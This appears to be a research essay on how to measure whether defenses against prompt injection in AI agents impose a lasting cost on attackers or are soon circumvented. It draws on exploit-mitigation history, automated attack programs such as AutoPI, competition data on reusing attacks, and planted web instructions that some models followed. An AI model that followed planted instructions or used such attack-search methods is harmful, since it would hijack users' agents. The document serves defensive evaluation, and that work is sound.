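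Early tests of exploit mitigations and agent defenses were too easy. The developers of StackGuard and of many agent defenses tested them mainly on existing attacks, and attacks adapted to the defenses were more successful. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) observe in *AutoPI* that as models improve, a test with fixed attacks increasingly measures how old those attacks are.

Attackers in both fields have also found ways around the blocked step, such as code reuse after DEP and the ZombieAgent attack after OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak.

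### Where the two records differ

These similarities make it reasonable to suspect that attackers will circumvent agent defenses too. But several differences affect what an attack costs.

Defenders can calculate the odds of guessing a canary in advance, but they have to keep measuring how often a classifier misjudges new attacks.

Repairs to a hosted AI model can reach users faster than exploit mitigations did. Six years after Microsoft introduced DEP, many application developers had still not turned it on. A company that hosts its own model can retrain it and move every user to the new version within weeks or months. Attackers then have less time to reuse a text that hijacks the agent, provided the company learns of the attack.

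A failed injection may go unnoticed because it can leave behind an ordinary answer, whereas a wrong guess at a memory address usually crashes the program. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to summarize web pages containing real planted instructions. The closed-source models pointed out the instructions in only 25.1% of trials, and small open models in 4.8%. In six cases, a model pointed out the instructions but also followed them.

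Attackers can also automate most of the search for text that hijacks an agent. AutoPI, a program by Damianakis and Psounis, uses a language model to write planted instructions based on a catalog of 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques. It tries them on the agent and revises the failures using a second model's comments. In the main test, each attempt took about a second of graphics processor (GPU) time. Partly automated tools for return-oriented programming did not appear until two to four years after Shacham's paper, but this difference is shrinking because AI models can now write software exploits too.

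### The "probabilistic NX bit"

The NX ("no-execute") bit is the permission that the processor checks under DEP. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine building a defense on a "probabilistic NX bit", which would usually, but not always, stop data from running as code. They think developers do something similar when they rely on a language model for security. An ordinary computer's security depends on hardware and software that behave predictably, but in many agents it also depends on the model.

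If the model correctly denies 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. Engineers can't prove that the model will always enforce a policy, though they sometimes can for ordinary code. Attackers can also search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but lead the model to break the policy.

The last of these points matters most, because the attacker's wording changes the odds that an attack on a language model succeeds. Random failure alone doesn't ruin a defense. An NX bit that failed at random once in a trillion attempts would still be very useful, much as ASLR is with 40 secret bits, because no choice of input would make it fail more often and nearly every failed attack would crash the program.

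Willison made a related argument in January 2025, calling a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" because attackers will look for the few that still work. His claim is about right if someone can find such an attack in an hour and send it to everyone, but it goes too far if finding one takes weeks and the result works on a single target.

Pirch and colleagues describe research on injection defenses as an attempt to build DEP for language models, because these defenses try to stop data from acting as instructions. But they add that, unlike DEP in hardware, the result is not a robust boundary. DEP still works correctly during a code-reuse attack, so the attacker has to go around it, whereas an injection detector can itself fail, and the attacker may need only better wording.

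Both groups recommend checks that don't depend on the model's judgment. Christodorescu and colleagues cite SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. They think it may be impossible to build a provable defense on a model that behaves unpredictably. That possibility is a good reason not to treat a model as a guaranteed boundary, but it doesn't establish how much work an attack takes.

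### One success rate, two outcomes

The numbers in this example are invented. Two companies, A and B, each add a new defense to their agents, and in both cases a skilled attacker needs 40 hours to develop a first working attack. Each further target at company A takes 35 hours, because the attacker has to redo most of the work. At company B each one takes an hour, because the same text works again with small changes.

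| Targets attacked | Company A, total hours | Company A, hours per target | Company B, total hours | Company B, hours per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 355 | 35.5 | 49 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 3,505 | 35.1 | 139 | 1.4 |

Each company now hires testers, who spend up to 50 hours on each of 20 scenarios and start from scratch every time. At both companies they succeed in 18 scenarios, an attack success rate of 90%. If they had stopped after 20 hours, both rates might have been close to zero. Either way, the rate reflects only D, the effort the first attack takes. To find the difference between the defenses, the companies would have to give each successful tester another target and time them again.

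Company A's defense continues to make attacks harder, while attackers have circumvented company B's for every target after the first. The table lists measurements that could help distinguish the two outcomes.

| Measurement | Result that favors lasting cost | Result that favors circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| Success at different attacker budgets | Success stays low as the budget grows | Success climbs steeply, or jumps after a discovery |
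| Hours or dollars to a first working attack | The cost stays high even for people who know how the defense works | The cost falls back once a method becomes public |
| Reuse on other targets and model versions | Each new target takes most of the work again | The same text works with small changes |
| Survival after a fix | Restoring the attack takes about as long as developing it | A small change restores the attack |
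| Steps per attack | Attackers need more steps, each with its own work | Attackers skip steps or automate them |
| Methods in real attacks | Blocked methods become rarer and nothing replaces them | Other methods increase as blocked ones decline |

### Success against the attacker's budget

The usual success rate counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out for jailbreaks. *Fair ASR* (2026), also on jailbreaks, instead calculates the rate at every budget B up to a maximum:

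success rate at B = targets broken within B queries / all targets

It also reports the average number of queries used, counting the full budget for any target that survives. If an attacker breaks one target on query 5 and another on query 20, but fails to break a third within 100, the average is about 42. The whole curve is more informative, because the third target might have survived a thousand queries and the average can understate its strength.

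*May I have your Attention?* (2025) proposes judging defenses by how the attack success rate changes as the attacker's budget grows. With a strong defense, the rate should rise only slightly even when the budget grows a great deal.

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attack programs. On Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, the best program broke 42.6% of AgentDojo scenarios on its first attempt and 87.4% within 100 attempts. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the best program broke only 6 of 97 scenarios, two more than AgentDojo's fixed attack. Adapting the attacks gained little, as one would expect if Haiku 5.5 imposes a lasting cost.

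But a curve can also be flat because the attacker searched poorly. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which a general adaptive attacker broke 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to a single technique broke 64%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, so its lower rate understated how vulnerable the model was.

The number of attempts is also a poor measure of the budget, because attempts vary widely in cost. One hundred AutoPI attempts can cost less than ten by PIMiner, one of the other programs. Plotting the curve against computing time or money would allow a fairer comparison.

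In the Gray Swan competition reported in March 2026, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and participants didn't run out of working attacks even on the most robust models. Successes against some models also rose sharply for a time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* links these rises for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of attacks that worked widely. Circumvention would produce such rises, because once someone has spent D, each further success requires only R.

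### Hours and dollars to a first attack

AutoPI's results allow a rough estimate of D in computing time. When the program worked through its whole catalog, it broke about 400 of roughly 950 AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B. This took 96 GPU-hours, including failed attempts, or about 14 GPU-minutes per broken scenario. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, each broken scenario cost around 70 cents.

The estimate leaves out the work of writing the program. AutoPI also had access to the user's task and the result of every attempt, which a real attacker usually would not have. The estimate is for an open model with no added defense. On Haiku 5.5, where the program broke only six scenarios, each success must have taken far more attempts.

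Some attack programs also need training. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training the most successful one would take about 78 GPU-hours on their hardware. Its developers have released a trained version, so others can skip that part of D.

The competition gives a rough measure of the effort human attackers need. Participants made about 12 attempts for each success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 for each success against Claude Opus 4.5. An attempt might take a minute or an afternoon, so the ratio between the two models is more useful than either number. If organizers also recorded how long participants worked, they could see whether people of similar skill take longer from one contest to the next.

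Prices are another possible source of evidence. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported in July 2026 that sellers on criminal forums were advertising injection tools from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. If they worked on well-defended agents, a subscription would replace most of D for the buyer. But Proofpoint calls the methods experimental, so the low price may only reflect low quality. Brokers have offered up to $2 million for an iPhone exploit chain, but they pay only if it works. Prices for injection tools would be better evidence if sellers had to demonstrate a success rate first.

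### Reuse on other targets and versions

The best data so far are on whether attacks can be reused. After the competition, the organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks unchanged on 15 models. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

The attacks worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had written some of them for the older version, which raises the 45% figure. The set included at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 were written for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked, at least 36% of the others did too. The new version therefore stopped many attacks that used to work, but attackers could still reuse a substantial share.

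A model's output varies, so an attack that fails once on a new target may have failed by chance. When the organizers repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models against the same model, the attacks worked again at least half the time, but many failed. Results on a new target therefore need to be compared with the success rate of repeats on the original model. The earlier finding that attacks on the most robust model often worked on the others comes from only 44 attacks.

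Averages can make reuse look harder than it is for a capable attacker. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, found that most attacks suited only one model and one goal, but a significant minority needed only minimal changes. One attack text made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of the behaviors tested, and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. These models are old, but attackers can still choose which attacks to reuse. R therefore depends on their most adaptable attack, and an average over all attacks overstates it.

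Testers can also reuse attacks against a new defense on the same model. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had worked on Qwen3.6-35B and reran each one once with Progent, DRIFT or ROPE added. On 351 scenarios, 7.7% worked again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. Some of the attacks might have failed a second time even without a defense, and the researchers didn't revise any of them. The test therefore shows that these defenses stop most ready-made attacks, but not how long an attacker would need to adapt one. The defenses also lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

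### Survival after a fix

When an old attack stops working after a fix, that is weak evidence that the agent will stay harder to hijack, because the developer may have trained the model on the text of that attack. A better test would be to give the repaired agent to the people who developed the attack and measure how long they take to hijack it again.

In the invented example, company B might repair its agents after every ten targets. If each repair forces the attacker to start over, ten targets take 49 hours, or 4.9 hours each. If a two-hour change gets past the repair, the next ten take only 11 hours, or 1.1 hours each. In that case the repairs barely slow the attacker, even if every old text stops working.

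Defending against one route of attack can also make another easier. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's finding that when it trained a model to recognize instructions planted in tool output, early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that the user had pasted in. Testers who reran only the tool-output attacks would have recorded an improvement and missed the new weakness.

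Developers will have to repeat these tests. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not a technical problem that one solves and leaves behind. If developers keep making repairs, they can usefully measure how long attackers take to get past each one. If equally skilled attackers needed more time with each repair, that would be evidence of a lasting cost, while consistently short times would suggest circumvention.

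Many instructions planted in web pages seem to stay there for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of pages that contained planted instructions in October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had such instructions. Testing new models on old instructions therefore realistically simulates attackers who plant instructions and leave them there, but not attackers who respond to a fix.

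### Steps per attack

Testers could count the steps in attacks on agents, as Weston did for browser exploits. For each successful attack, they would record what the attacker had to do, such as reaching the agent, getting the model to follow the attacker's instructions, using a permitted tool and hiding the result from the user.

The competition measured how often attacks that caused the harmful action also met its rules for the agent's visible answer, such as concealing the attack. About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the harmful action, and 53% of those met the rules. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were about 2% and 24%. The rules thus removed about half of the successes against Gemini and three-quarters against Claude.

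Testers could also count how many techniques a planted text has to combine. In *PIAtlas* (2026), the paper behind AutoPI's catalog, Damianakis and Psounis found that the median attack template in curated collections combines three techniques. AutoPI used only one at a time on Qwen3.6-35B, and its successful texts had a median length of 31 words, so attacks on that model evidently don't have to be elaborate. If only combinations worked on a later model, that would suggest that attacking it takes more effort.

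But more steps don't always mean more work for the attacker. A program may find the right combination unattended, and in a composition attack the agent carries out the steps itself. Testers would need to record the time spent on each step as well as the number of steps.

### Methods used in real attacks

Laboratory tests measure what attackers could do, but most of the instructions people have actually planted on the web for AI systems are crude. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two services that scan the internet, and confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and 99% were written to replace the model's task outright. Only 13 were written to steal data. Many weren't attacks on users. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material from AI systems, and about 3,100 were meant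 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot.

In the main web archive, the researchers found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000, much rarer than the one in 10,000 used earlier to illustrate false alarms. But they searched for known phrases and would have missed subtler injections, which lowers the count and makes real injections look blunter than they are. The archive also leaves out private email and most social media.

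The planted texts rarely worked. The researchers chose 100 and tested each on the 13 models with four versions of the page. Closed-source models followed the instructions in 0.6% of trials and small open models in 4.2%. The rate for small models was highest, at 8%, when they received only the page's plain text. With the full page code, some models failed because the input was too long, so the lower attack success rates there partly reflect crashes rather than resistance. The models only had to write summaries, so the test doesn't cover what an agent with tools might have done.

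Google found similarly simple attacks in its own scan of the public web, published in April 2026. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Most of the injected texts seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners.

This may not be a success for agent defenses, because attackers may not have needed better methods yet. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to change because attacks on people still work so well. Google likewise thinks that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that injections used to be difficult and often failed to make an AI system do anything useful to the attacker. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

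Some evidence suggests that defenses influence which methods attackers choose. Damianakis and Psounis report that disguised text, social engineering and imitations of a trusted source's format were far more common in attacks against a live defense than in curated collections of attacks. But the two sets came from different groups of attackers, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed methods after a defense appeared. It does suggest that common tests cover the wrong mix of techniques. The agent benchmarks Damianakis and Psounis examined included only two to four of their six classes of technique.

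A company that runs agents could get closer to an answer by introducing a new defense for some users first, then using its logs to count attempts and successes by method for both groups over the same months. Comparing the groups matters because attacks might increase as agents become more valuable targets, which would affect both. If attackers used the blocked methods less against protected users and other methods more, they would be getting around the defense, as in the displacement experiment described earlier. If successful attacks declined and stayed low, the defense would probably have made attacks harder in a lasting way, provided the company could detect the attacks that succeeded.
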